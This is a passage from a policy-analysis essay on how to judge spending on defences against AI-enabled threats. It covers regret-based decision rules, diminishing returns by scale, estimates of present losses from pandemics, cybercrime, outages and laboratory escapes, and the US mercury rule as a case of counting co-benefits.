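Without the threat, the best choice is X, with a net benefit of 50, while Z loses 100, so its regret is 150. With the threat, the best choice is Z, with a net benefit of 3,900, while X brings 250, so its regret is 3,650. The rule picks Z, whose largest regret is only 150. Z is the only defence with no present payoff, and the "no-regret" label excludes it more firmly than it excludes the others. If the government could buy any combination and the benefits added up, the rule would favour buying all three, with a largest regret of 140.

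The "no-regret" label and Savage's rule diverge because they compare an option with different things. In climate policy, "no-regret" means better than doing nothing. X always beats doing nothing, so a government that buys X never wishes it had kept the money. Savage's rule compares the option with the best choice in hindsight. A government that bought X and then suffered the attack that Z would have stopped would have a lot to regret in the ordinary sense, but the label covers only the regret of having spent money for nothing.

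This also happens outside invented examples. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), researchers built 100 versions of the models that economists use to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against climate damage. They derived a policy from each version, tested every policy against the range of possible futures, and chose the one with the smallest maximum regret. Planning for the chance that a model is wrong favoured faster cuts. So although "no-regret" in climate policy usually describes the cheapest first steps, minimising the maximum regret can justify going well beyond them.

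### Whether the regret rule is a better guide

A rule that doesn't use probabilities is attractive when people can't agree on them. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes two ways AI policy fails under deep uncertainty. Either the parties can't agree on the underlying assumptions and nothing happens, or they rely on one forecast and their plans fail when it is wrong. Anderson and Zachary add that public bodies' decisions can be worth a lot to particular firms, so these bodies like a clear procedure that protects them from suspicions of favouritism.

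The regret rule also avoids a weakness of the simpler worst-case rule, which prepares for the worst outcome. If a disaster in one scenario ruins everyone whatever the government does, the worst-case rule chooses the option that makes that disaster slightly less bad, even if that option does much worse in every other scenario. The regret rule counts only the differences that the choice makes. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs between 0 and 1. Minimax regret did slightly better, with an average cost of 0.329 against 0.343 for the worst-case rule.

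But under the regret rule, planners would choose Z whether the chance of the AI threat was one in two or one in a million. At one in a million, Z costs 100 a year and returns 0.004. Anyone who can add a scenario with a large enough loss, and a defence that would prevent it, can also get that defence chosen. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who adopt the rule often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. When the decision is about a single quantity, such as the size of a stockpile, at most two scenarios determine the answer, however many the planners include.

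Adding an option that the rule rejects can also change which of the others it chooses. Suppose an engineering firm proposes to run every water plant in the country from one automated control room. This would bring a net gain of 5,000 without the AI threat and a net loss of 2,000 with it, because attackers could then shut off all the water at once. The best result without the threat rises from 50 to 5,000, which raises the regrets in that scenario to 4,950 for X and 5,100 for Z. The rule rejects the control room, whose maximum regret is the largest at 5,900. But X now has the smallest maximum regret, so the government buys X instead of Z. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit this.

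The statistician Herman Chernoff made the same objection in 1954. Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that there is generally a minimax-regret choice that no other option dominates, meaning that no other option is at least as good in every scenario and better in some. He doesn't think the rule's sensitivity to the list of options is a good enough reason to abandon it. X and Z are both undominated here, so the rule makes a defensible choice in each case. This defends the rule against the charge of irrationality, but it gives little help to an official who has to explain why a rejected water project changed the country's medical stockpile.

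Savage himself later proved that a person whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions must act as if maximizing an expected value, with some probability attached to each scenario. A choice between X and Z therefore implies a judgment about p, even if the person refuses to state one. The two have equal expected net benefits when p is 150 / 3,800, or about 3.9%. Z is the better bet if p is higher than that, and X if it is lower. The "no-regret" label and the regret rule both let the buyer choose without saying whether they think p is above or below that threshold.

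The climate study's method is a reasonable compromise. The researchers averaged over uncertain quantities within each version of the model and used regret only for the choice between versions. Similarly, an analyst of AI defences could use averages for influenza and ransomware, where there are records, and regret for the AI scenarios. The answer would still depend on which AI scenarios the analyst included.

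### Better than nothing is a low bar

Passing the co-benefit test shows that a defence is better than doing nothing, but a health ministry with a fixed budget has other uses for the money. Suppose it has 100 to spend and could expand a vaccination programme that would return 200. Clean air, with N = 150, passes the test, but choosing it over the vaccinations would lose the ministry 50 a year. If every 100 in the budget could return 200 elsewhere, a defence has to return at least 200 for each 100 it costs. X then fails, and Z at a p of 5% exactly matches the vaccinations.

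The ranking of the defences also changes with p. If the government can afford only one, X is best below about 3.9%, Z is best above it, and Y is never the right choice. At 3%, Z is worth its cost, with a benefit of 120, but X brings 156 (150 + 6). Someone who asked only whether Z passed the full test would buy it and get less benefit than X would have brought.

Stewart and Mueller used this comparison to propose moving money between existing measures. They would cut the air marshals by 75%, to $300 million a year, double the budget of the armed pilots to $44 million, and fit the barriers to every aircraft. By their estimate, this could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year with at most a negligible loss of security. Almost all of the saving comes from the air marshals, which an earlier study by the same researchers had found not to be cost-effective, unlike the reinforced cockpit doors.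 An AI defence with a large constituency and a persuasive account of its present benefits could become expensive in the same way.

A defence that passes the test on its own may also fail it once another is in place, because the two prevent some of the same losses. If air filters and a vaccination drive would each prevent 150 of influenza losses alone, the two together might prevent 220. Whichever the city buys second adds only 70, so it fails if it costs 100. Stewart and Mueller's model treats each layer of aviation security as independent, though they acknowledge that removing one layer can change how well the others work. Lists of "no-regret" policies usually give each item's benefit as if the others didn't exist, so the benefit of the whole list is likely to be smaller than the sum of those figures.

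### How much to build

Most defences can be built at different scales. A country can stockpile a million respirators or fifty million, and filter the air in one clinic or in every public building. The first units usually go where they do the most good, so each further unit adds less against present threats. A yes-or-no test of the whole programme doesn't show this decline.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country buys respirators in lots that each cost 10 a year to buy, store and replace. Each lot would bring an added benefit of 100 if an AI-enabled pandemic arrived.

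| Lot | Cost | Present benefit | Present benefit of the stockpile so far | Cost of the stockpile so far | Break-even probability of this lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 | None needed |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 45 | 20 | None needed |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 53 | 30 | 2% |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 57 | 40 | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 59 | 50 | 8% |

The stockpile of five lots passes the co-benefit test because it returns 59 for a cost of 50. But only the first two lots cover their own cost. The other three cost 30 and return 14 against present threats, a loss that the surplus from the first two outweighs in the total. A supporter could truthfully say that the whole stockpile pays for itself without AI, even though three of its five lots need the AI threat to justify their cost. The correct comparison is between the extra cost and the extra benefit of each step, as Stewart and Mueller also insist.

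The test can also wrongly reject spending when it is applied only to a measure as a whole. Y fails with N = 60 and C = 100, but its most useful quarter might cost 25 and return 40. A government that required all of Y to pass would miss a purchase that is worthwhile on present threats alone. A sceptic and a worried expert could both support that quarter while disagreeing about the rest.

In the respirator example, someone with a p of zero would buy two lots, and someone with a p of 5% would buy three, because the third lot breaks even at 2% and the fourth at 6%. At 10%, all five are worth buying. Present threats can therefore justify starting a programme without justifying its full size. This matters for the proposals of Toner and the Institute for Progress, who want to build defences before an expected surge in attackers' abilities. If the AI threat is serious, the right stockpile is probably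 much bigger than ordinary pandemics would justify. If the debate ends once everyone has accepted the smaller stockpile, the AI threat will not have affected how much the country buys.

### Defences that make an AI threat worse

The claim that passing is a sufficient reason depends on A not being negative, but sometimes it is. Stewart and Mueller point out that the reinforced cockpit doors fitted after 2001 would protect hijackers who got inside while the door was open. The door is still a good defence, because getting inside is difficult. But its value depends on which attack occurs, and a test based only on the common kind would miss the danger.

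Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group of policies, which includes open models, could do this on a larger scale if a superintelligence arrived. They note that even without one, when many products rely on the same AI model, a flaw in it exposes them all, just as the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s made it a good target for worms. A city might replace its hospitals' assorted security software with one excellent AI product and suffer fewer intrusions every year, until an attacker bypassed that product and reached every hospital on the same day.

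The full test can handle such cases. If a defence costs 100, prevents 150 of present losses and adds 2,000 of harm when the AI threat arises, its total benefit is 150 − 2,000p. It is worth buying only while p is below 2.5%, so the break-even probability is now an upper limit. Someone who dismisses the AI threat would still call this defence "no-regret", but someone worried about AI would pay to keep it out, so the supposed common ground between them disappears. The co-benefit test doesn't show this because it leaves out A.

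A defence can also do damage by closing off a better one, which is why the IPCC's broader definition of "no regrets" mentioned lock-in. Anderson and Zachary set this problem aside for simplicity, along with the possibility that a decision makes the future it was meant for more likely. Both are hard to put in a table, but a rough estimate is often possible. Suppose the city's ventilation refit brings a net 20 a year against influenza, but its ducts can't take finer filters that would be worth another 300 in an AI-enabled attack. At a p of 10%, the lost opportunity has an expected cost of 30 a year, more than the refit gains. Wider ducts that fit the finer filters might add 5 a year to the price, which would be worth paying if p were above 5 / 300, or about 1.7%.

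## How large are the losses from pandemics, cybercrime and accidents today?

The yearly benefit N of a defence is the expected annual loss from a threat multiplied by the share of that loss the defence would prevent. Air filters that would prevent a tenth of a city's annual damage from respiratory infections are worth $10 million a year if that damage is estimated at $100 million, and $20 million if it is estimated at $200 million. An advocate can therefore double N by choosing the larger estimate, with no new evidence about the filters. Published estimates of present losses often differ by much more than a factor of two.

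### Pandemics: an average made of rare years

The expected annual loss weights the loss from each possible disaster by its probability. A pandemic that would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of starting in any year adds $100 billion a year. That probability is hard to estimate because severe pandemics are too rare to judge their frequency from the records of one country or one century.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled a list of 476 epidemics since 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity as yearly deaths per thousand people alive at the time. To estimate the relative frequency of large and small epidemics, they used only those up to 1945, since vaccines and drugs cut many later ones short. The relative frequencies followed a single curve, though the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. Combining that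 curve with the number of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019, they estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza occurs every 400 years on average, and one like Covid-19 every 59 years.

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, worked from a version corrected in 2023 and put a Covid-scale pandemic at one in 105 years. With their parameters, the probability that a given year brings an epidemic of intensity i or worse is roughly

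0.133 × (1 + 125i)^−0.71

Covid-19 had an intensity of about 0.32 deaths per thousand people a year, and the probability of a pandemic at least that intense is just under 1%. The exponent of −0.71 makes the losses heavy-tailed, so a few rare events make up most of the total. Expected deaths are the area under this curve, and with an exponent between −1 and 0 that area grows without limit as the maximum pandemic size rises. Each doubling of the maximum raises expected deaths by about a fifth. The average is therefore finite only because the analyst sets a maximum. Glennerster and colleagues set it at 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year, which corresponds to the highest credible death toll for 1918, 100 million people over three years.

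Pandemics cause an estimated $712 billion in losses worldwide a year, and deaths make up 73% of that total. The estimate values each death at $1.3 million, a "value of a statistical life" that economists derive from what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in their risk of dying. It also includes lost economic output, estimated from five past outbreaks, and the future earnings that children lose when schools close.

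| Assumption changed | Expected annual loss (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 712 |
| Pandemics half as likely | 356 |
| Pandemics twice as likely | 1,165 |
| Maximum intensity halved | 494 |
| No maximum short of human extinction | 1,486 |
| Discount rate of 2% instead of 4% | 2,136 |

The $2.1 trillion in the last row is higher because of a lower discount rate, not more deaths. Glennerster and colleagues calculated a constant yearly sum equivalent to all future losses, which grow as people get richer. That sum is this year's expected loss multiplied by r / (r − y), where r is the discount rate and y is the growth rate of income per person. With y at 1.6%, the multiplier is 1.67 when r is 4% and 5 when r is 2%. This year's expected loss is about $427 billion in both cases. Because the $2.1 trillion includes the effect of decades of economic growth, it is not directly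 comparable with this year's bill for filters.

The same formula implies an average of about 240,000 pandemic deaths a year, most of them from rare, severe epidemics. About 87% of the deaths come from epidemics at least as intense as Covid-19, without which the average would be around 30,000 a year. More than half of all the deaths come from epidemics at least as intense as that of 1918, which occur about once in 800 years under these parameters.

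Glennerster and colleagues estimate that a pandemic ten times as intense causes only about three times as much lost output. Removing the maximum on pandemic intensity therefore raises the yearly loss of output only from $112 billion to $118 billion, while the yearly loss from deaths rises from $519 billion to $1,283 billion. A finance ministry that counts only output can largely ignore the argument about extinction-scale plagues, but it leaves out most of the harm.

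Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, estimated the loss from influenza pandemics alone at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. Studies that count only lost income arrive at about $80 billion. The $500 billion total is close to the $427 billion estimate partly by accident. Fan and colleagues expect 720,000 deaths a year, three times as many as in the $427 billion estimate, but their figures imply a value of roughly $580,000 per death, less than half as much. They also relied on an insurance model that put the yearly probability of a repeat of 1918 at 0.5% to 1%, two to four times Marani and colleagues' figure. Glennerster and colleagues suspect that such estimates give too little weight to progress in fighting disease.

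*The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk*, an earlier version by Fan, Jamison and Summers, puts the total at $570 billion and attributes about 95% of it to pandemics that would kill more than 7 million people. Excluding those pandemics leaves about $29 billion. Excluding them is understandable because nobody has good data on them, but it amounts to assuming that they cost nothing.

The heavy tail also makes it hard to check afterwards whether a defence was worth buying. If a Covid-scale pandemic happens once in 105 years, about nine decades in ten will pass without one. A city that installs filters based on their average savings will probably save much less than that over the life of the equipment, and an auditor who looks only at those years could call a sound purchase a waste.

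### Influenza and colds

Ordinary respiratory infections return every winter, so their cost is much easier to estimate than that of pandemics. The World Health Organization attributes 290,000 to 650,000 deaths a year to seasonal influenza, more than the 240,000 that Glennerster and colleagues' parameters imply for an average year of pandemics. At $1.3 million each, these deaths would cost $377 billion to $845 billion a year. That probably overstates the loss, because most of the dead are old and valuing the years of life lost would give a much smaller figure.

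National estimates also depend on how deaths are valued. Molinari and colleagues estimated in 2007 that influenza costs the United States $10.4 billion a year in medical care and $16.3 billion in lost earnings, but $87.1 billion in total when deaths are priced as statistical lives. Colds and similar infections kill few people but keep many at home. Fendrick and colleagues estimated in 2003 that they cost the United States about $40 billion a year, more than half of it in lost work. These losses matter a great deal to the case for clean air because they recur every year and don't depend on how likely one thinks a severe pandemic is.

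### Cybercrime: from $21 billion to $6 trillion

Estimates of pandemic losses differ because large pandemics are rare. Estimates of cybercrime losses differ even more, even though cybercrime happens every day, because most victims never report it to anyone who collects statistics.

The most solid number comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims reported losses of $20.877 billion in 2025, in just over a million complaints. The total for 2001 was $17.8 million. Fraud accounted for 85% of the 2025 losses, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). IC3 lists investment scams first, at $8.6 billion, followed by $3 billion from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment.

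Ransomware, the crime that advocates of stronger cyber defences mention most, accounts for very little of the $21 billion in reported losses. IC3 received more than 3,600 complaints about it, with losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 each. According to Security Point Break (2026), the FBI warns that such figures are often too low because many victims leave out downtime, lost business and the cost of repairs. Those costs are nearly the whole loss for a hospital that spends a month on paper records. The $21 billion is therefore a poor measure of what network security could save, since most of it was lost by people who were persuaded to hand over money.

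Under-reporting means the true total is higher. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, adjusted the FBI's figures and estimated losses of $148.2 billion for 2025, seven times the reported sum and about $1,009 per household (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). The federation also measured AI-enabled fraud for the first time, at $6.3 billion, so AI already plays a part in a small share of today's losses. If people who lose their savings report more often than people who lose $50, unreported losses are smaller on average than reported ones, and scaling up the reported total overstates them.

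Commercial estimates are far larger. Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* mentions one firm's estimate of about $1 trillion a year in 2019 and another's forecast of $6 trillion by 2021. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so if every country lost the same share of its output as the United States, reported losses would be about $84 billion worldwide and the federation's adjusted figure about $600 billion, a tenth of the $6 trillion forecast. That forecast equals about 6% of world output in 2021, whereas Glennerster and colleagues put the loss of output from Covid-19 at 3.6% a year. Theft moves money between people, so some of the loss would not show up in output, but losses larger than the pandemic's would be hard to miss.

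### How a survey turns one answer into billions

Part of the gap comes from surveys, in which a single answer can add billions of dollars to an estimate. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) gives the example of a survey of 1,000 people in which one person reports losing $50,000. That is $50 per person surveyed, or $10 billion when extrapolated to 200 million adults. A single unverified claim of $7,500 would add $1.5 billion.

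In a 2006 US Federal Trade Commission survey of identity theft, with about 5,000 respondents, researchers discarded two answers that together would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, tripling it. One didn't describe identity theft, and the other contradicted the record. Researchers usually have no way to check survey answers, and the errors don't cancel out. People can't report a loss below zero, but they can exaggerate one without limit, so mistakes push the total up.

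Refusals also distort survey estimates. If half of all victims answer a survey but only a tenth of everyone else does, the sample contains about five times as many victims as it should. When a crime has fewer victims than there are people who lie or misremember in surveys, no sample is large enough to tell the two groups apart.

Cybercrime losses are hard to estimate even with a careful survey, because they are heavy-tailed. In an older set of IC3 complaints, the average loss was $5,580 and the median $575. Florêncio and Herley calculate that, if losses follow the power-law curve often used for wealth, a gap that wide means 1% of victims account for 78% of the money lost. Training that protects most people from most scams could therefore leave most of the losses untouched if it fails to reach that 1%.

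### Counting the locks as well as the thefts

The rest of the gap between cybercrime estimates comes from what each one counts as a cost. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012), which began with a request from the UK Ministry of Defence, separated direct losses, indirect losses and spending on defence. It found that the crimes that usually cause the most alarm cost the least. Tax and welfare fraud, much of which has moved online, cost a typical citizen a few hundred pounds, euros or dollars a year. Frauds that the internet had changed substantially, such as payment card fraud, cost a few pounds, euros or dollars, and crimes that exist only because of computers cost tens of pence or cents.

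The indirect and defence costs of those new crimes could be ten times what the criminals earned. One botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on blocking spam. Clayton (2019), one of the researchers, put defence spending at about $100 a person and reported similar results when the team repeated the study seven years later.

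Estimates of cybercrime losses can truthfully include spending on security, which raises the total. But a new security product usually adds to that spending, and reduces it only where it replaces something else. An estimate that includes security spending will therefore overstate how much a better product could save.

*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) found that about half of all property crime, by volume and by value, now happens online. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), the researchers' short account on Light Blue Touchpaper, adds serious collateral damage from cyber-weapons such as NotPetya, a worm that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and disabled companies around the world. The White House put NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion, more than all the cybercrime losses Americans reported to the FBI in 2021. A count of ordinary crime in a quiet year would miss such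 an event.

For the United States, $21 billion to $148 billion a year is a usable range for losses from cybercrime, which is mostly fraud. Estimates in the trillions are too weak to support a claim that any defence pays for itself.

### Faulty updates and laboratory escapes

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to a program that runs deep inside Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but these included computers that airlines, banks and hospitals depended on. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines alone claimed $500 million. Total losses were larger, because the Parametrix estimate leaves out smaller firms, other countries and the time of stranded passengers.

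The expected annual loss from outages depends on how often they happen as well as how much each one costs. In 2010 a faulty update from another security company, McAfee, also disabled Windows computers, but did less damage. If an outage like CrowdStrike's happens once in 20 years, the large American companies lose an average of $0.27 billion a year. If it happens once in five years, they lose about $1.1 billion. Two events are too few to show which rate is more accurate, and the older record may no longer apply because many firms increasingly depend on a few suppliers.

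Most recorded laboratory escapes are small. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. SARS infected people in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and one person died in the outbreak that followed in China. The worst confirmed case is the release of anthrax from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed at least 66 people. Together these incidents killed about 70 people in half a century, or 1.4 a year.

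That average would be much higher if it included the 1977 influenza pandemic. Many virologists suspect the virus came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial because it was so similar to strains from about 1950. A common estimate is that it killed 700,000 people, which would raise the average to about 14,000 deaths a year. The origin of Covid-19 is also disputed, and if it came from a laboratory, the average would rise by at least another 140,000. Estimates of pandemic losses already include these deaths, so adding a separate benefit for preventing laboratory escapes would count them twice.

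### Deliberate biological attacks

The record of biological terrorism is shorter still. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill, none of whom died. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and harmed nobody. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. States have done far more harm with biological weapons, above all Japan in its war against China, though the number of deaths remains uncertain.

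The record of five deaths in about 50 years, which taken literally would justify almost no spending, is too short to show much about the risk of large attacks. If the true probability of an attack that kills many thousands were 6% a year, there would still be a chance of about 5% of seeing none in 50 years (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045). So at the usual statistical threshold, the record can exclude only annual probabilities above about 6%. If such an attack cost $1 trillion, the expected annual loss could be anywhere from nearly nothing to $60 billion. Narrowing that range requires other evidence, such as intelligence about what groups are trying to do.

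### Where the choice of figure decides the verdict

Suppose a measure against fraud costs $5 billion a year and would prevent a tenth of American losses from cybercrime. Using the FBI's total, N is $2.1 billion and the measure fails the co-benefit test, but using the Consumer Federation's total, N is $14.8 billion and it passes easily. Suppose a measure against pandemics also costs $5 billion and would prevent 2% of the world's losses. N is $7 billion on Glennerster and colleagues' lowest estimate and $43 billion on their highest, so the measure passes on either. It fails only if the estimate leaves out the largest pandemics, because 2% of Fan and colleagues' remaining $29 billion is about $0.6 billion.

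The choice of estimate can therefore reverse a verdict only when the cost lies between the lowest and highest values of N. The ratio in the table shows how wide that range is.

| Threat | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year | Ratio | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pandemics, world | $356 billion | $2,136 billion | 6 | Frequency of pandemics, discount rate |
| Influenza pandemics, world | $29 billion | $570 billion | 20 | Whether to count those that kill over 7 million |
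| Seasonal influenza, US | $27 billion | $87 billion | 3 | Whether to price deaths as statistical lives |
| Cybercrime, US | $21 billion | $148 billion | 7 | Adjustment for unreported losses |
| Cybercrime, world | $84 billion | $6,000 billion | About 70 | Scaled-up US reports against a commercial forecast |
| Outages like CrowdStrike's, largest US firms | $0.27 billion | $1.1 billion | 4 | One in 20 years or one in five |
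| Laboratory escapes, world, deaths only | $1.8 million | $18 billion | About 10,000 | Whether the 1977 influenza was an escape |
| Biological terrorism, world | Nearly zero | $60 billion, if one large attack costs $1 trillion | No stable value | No large attack on record |

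## Which of those losses may be counted in a defence's favour?

Two analysts can agree on a city's influenza losses and on how many infections a set of filters would prevent, but disagree about whether the filters pass the co-benefit test. One may leave out infections that a vaccination drive would have prevented anyway, or deaths in the next town, while the other includes them. Each choice changes N, the yearly benefit against present non-AI threats. American regulators have argued for more than a decade over a choice of this kind concerning mercury from power plants.

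### Mercury, and the particles that come with it

In 1990 Congress required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control a long list of hazardous air pollutants, but told it to study power plants first and regulate them only if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA made that finding in 2000 and, after litigation, issued the rule in 2012. Equipment that keeps mercury and other toxic substances out of the air also removes fine particles, which shorten many people's lives, and sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns into fine particles.

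According to *Michigan v. EPA*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2015), the agency expected the rule to cost power plants $9.6 billion a year. The benefits of reducing the hazardous pollutants that it could express in money came to $4 million to $6 million. Including the benefits of reducing the other pollutants brought the total to $37 billion to $90 billion.

| Benefits counted | Yearly benefit | Result at a cost of $9.6 billion |
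|---|---|---|
| Hazardous pollutants only | $4–6 million | Fails |
| Other pollutants only | About $37–90 billion | Passes |
| All pollutants | $37–90 billion | Passes |

Twenty-three states and many industry groups sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against EPA in 2015. EPA had argued that it didn't have to consider cost when it decided whether to regulate at all, and the majority held that it did. The cost was 1,600 to 2,400 times the benefit of cutting the hazardous pollutants alone, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Implications of Michigan v. EPA for Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants*. The four dissenting justices counted all the benefits and found a net gain of up to $80 billion a year. The majority did not decide whether an agency may count side benefits, and it left the rule in force.

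EPA then considered the cost and confirmed its finding in 2016. In 2020, under President Trump, it withdrew the finding, arguing that only the benefits from the targeted pollutants should count. It restored the finding in 2023, under President Biden, and tightened the limits in 2024. In February 2026, during Trump's second term, it repealed the 2024 changes, which put the 2012 limits back in force (Hart-Curran, *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, 2026). Its main reason for the repeal was that the stricter limits cost too much for the extra risk they removed, according to JD Supra's *EPA Rolls Back Power Plant Air Toxics Updates*. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) puts the savings for industry at $670 million. Twenty environmental and health organisations sued in March.

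The co-benefit test counts only the benefits a measure wasn't meant to bring, whereas EPA in 2020 counted only the benefit the mercury rule was meant to bring. Under the test, someone who didn't care about mercury still had a good reason to support the rule. But many of its opponents argued that cleaner air in general was outside the rule's proper scope. Advocates of AI defences who hope to persuade sceptics with savings on influenza may get the same reply.

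### Counting every benefit, or aiming at each harm

*Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues, 2020) examined 48 major air-quality rules that EPA issued between 1997 and 2019. Side benefits made up 46% of the rules' total benefits on average, and 96% of the value of those side benefits came from reducing fine particles. Without the side benefits, exactly half of the rules would have cost more than they returned.

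The economists think the difference between a benefit and a "co-benefit" is only a matter of wording. In 1974 Congress imposed a speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel, and the limit also reduced road deaths. On their view, the lives saved count as much as if the law had aimed to save them. This is the standard view in economics, and it seems clearly right for deciding whether a policy makes society better off.

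Critics reply that if cleaner air is worth so much, the government should pursue it with a rule designed for it. Susan Dudley, who had overseen federal regulation for President George W. Bush, wrote in 2012 that confronting the particles directly would reduce them more cost-effectively than a rule about toxic pollutants. Aldy and colleagues tested this argument with a small model. Let x₁ be the effort a plant puts into controlling mercury and x₂ the effort it puts into controlling particles. Each also removes some of the other pollutant:

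mercury removed = x₁ + γ₂x₂

particles removed = x₂ + γ₁x₁

The two γs are fractions between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that γ₁ is 0.5, γ₂ is 0.2, and the cost in millions of dollars is (x₁² + x₂²) / 100. The cheapest way to remove 100 units of mercury is to set x₁ at 96 and x₂ at 19, which costs $96 million and also removes 67 units of particles. A rule aimed at particles could remove the same 67 units for $36 million, with x₁ at 27 and x₂ at 54, but it would remove only 38 units of mercury. The critics are right that removing the particles this way costs $60 million less, but they leave out the 62 units of mercury that would no longer be removed. Because mercury is the side benefit of the particle rule, Aldy and colleagues conclude that the argument against counting co-benefits works in general only if one already ignores them.

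This is a good defence of the mercury rule, but advocates of AI defences can't use it within the co-benefit test. The test deliberately leaves out the AI threat, so it compares air filters with vaccination on ordinary disease alone. In the earlier invented example, vaccination brought a benefit of 200, and clean air brought 150 for the same money. Clean air brings another 200 in a year with an AI-enabled attack, so if vaccination does nothing against that attack, clean air matches it only if the chance of an attack is at least 25% a year. A sceptic who accepts all these figures can therefore still prefer vaccination, and the only good answer is to argue about the AI threat.

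However, the cheaper alternative has to be one the government will actually adopt. When EPA withdrew its mercury finding in May 2020, a rule aimed directly at particles could have replaced it, but three weeks earlier the agency had proposed not to tighten its national limit on particles. If a government drops a ventilation programme because vaccines are cheaper and then doesn't buy the vaccines, it gets neither benefit.

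A high share of side benefits can also be misleading, because analysts can only count benefits they know how to value. Methods for valuing the harm from fine particles were well established, while those for mercury were still being developed. Aldy and colleagues note that agencies also have little reason to value further benefits once the total exceeds the cost. The estimate of $4 million to $6 million is therefore probably far below the true value of reducing mercury and the other toxic pollutants. The benefits of AI defences are similarly hard to value, because there is no record of AI-enabled pandemics.

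The law may let an agency count fewer benefits than an economist would. A court could decide that an agency with powers over AI risks may not justify a costly rule by the colds it prevents. Judges have had more say over such questions since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Legislators can avoid the problem by naming several purposes in the law. Congress introduced fuel-economy standards in 1975 to save oil, and in 2007 it added the goal of reducing greenhouse gases. A law on pandemic defences could likewise name natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks.

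### When two defences claim the same loss

Suppose fraud costs a country $10 billion a year. Better filtering of scam messages would cut this by 40%, and bank checks on unusual transfers would cut it by 30%. Their advocates claim $4 billion and $3 billion, or $7 billion together. But once the filters work, only $6 billion of fraud is left, and the bank checks save 30% of that, or $1.8 billion. The total saving is

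10 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 5.8

or $5.8 billion. This assumes that the bank checks work equally well on the frauds that the filters miss. If both measures mostly stop the same clumsy scams, the total could be as low as $4 billion. It reaches $7 billion only if each one stops frauds that the other would have let through.

As with clean air and vaccination earlier, whether a measure passes the co-benefit test can depend on which measure comes first. If the filters and the bank checks each cost $2.5 billion a year, both pass alone. After the filters are in place, the bank checks add $1.8 billion in co-benefits and fail. If the bank checks come first, the filters still add $2.8 billion and pass. Officials could avoid favouring whichever measure came first by averaging the two orders. This credits the filters with $3.4 billion and the bank checks with $2.4 billion, so the bank checks narrowly fail.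 Together the two measures return $5.8 billion for $5 billion and pass, but the filters alone leave a larger net gain, $1.5 billion against $0.8 billion.

Critics of the mercury rule raised a similar objection about existing rules. Gray argued in 2015 that EPA double-counts whenever it credits a new rule with particle reductions that other rules already require. Aldy and colleagues agree that this would be a mistake, and EPA's own guidelines tell analysts to assume full compliance with existing rules. But a new rule can push plants beyond what the old rule requires, and leaving out that extra reduction would undercount the benefit. Whether this happens depends on how strict the new rule is and on the cheapest way to meet both rules.

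They also describe a rebound. If a new rule happens to cut particles at a plant that was only just meeting its particle limit, the plant can spend less on its other particle controls and return to the limit, leaving as many particles in the air as before. Something similar could happen with AI defences if a company installs a better mail filter and then cancels its staff training, so that as many fraudulent emails succeed as before. In that case the benefit is the money saved on training, and the company shouldn't also claim a reduction in fraud.

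The assumption of full compliance fits cyber defences less well. Many organisations neglect security measures that the rules already require, so a programme that gets them to comply would prevent losses. Analysts should credit it with preventing those losses, provided they haven't already credited the original rule with doing so.

### Crimes that already involve AI

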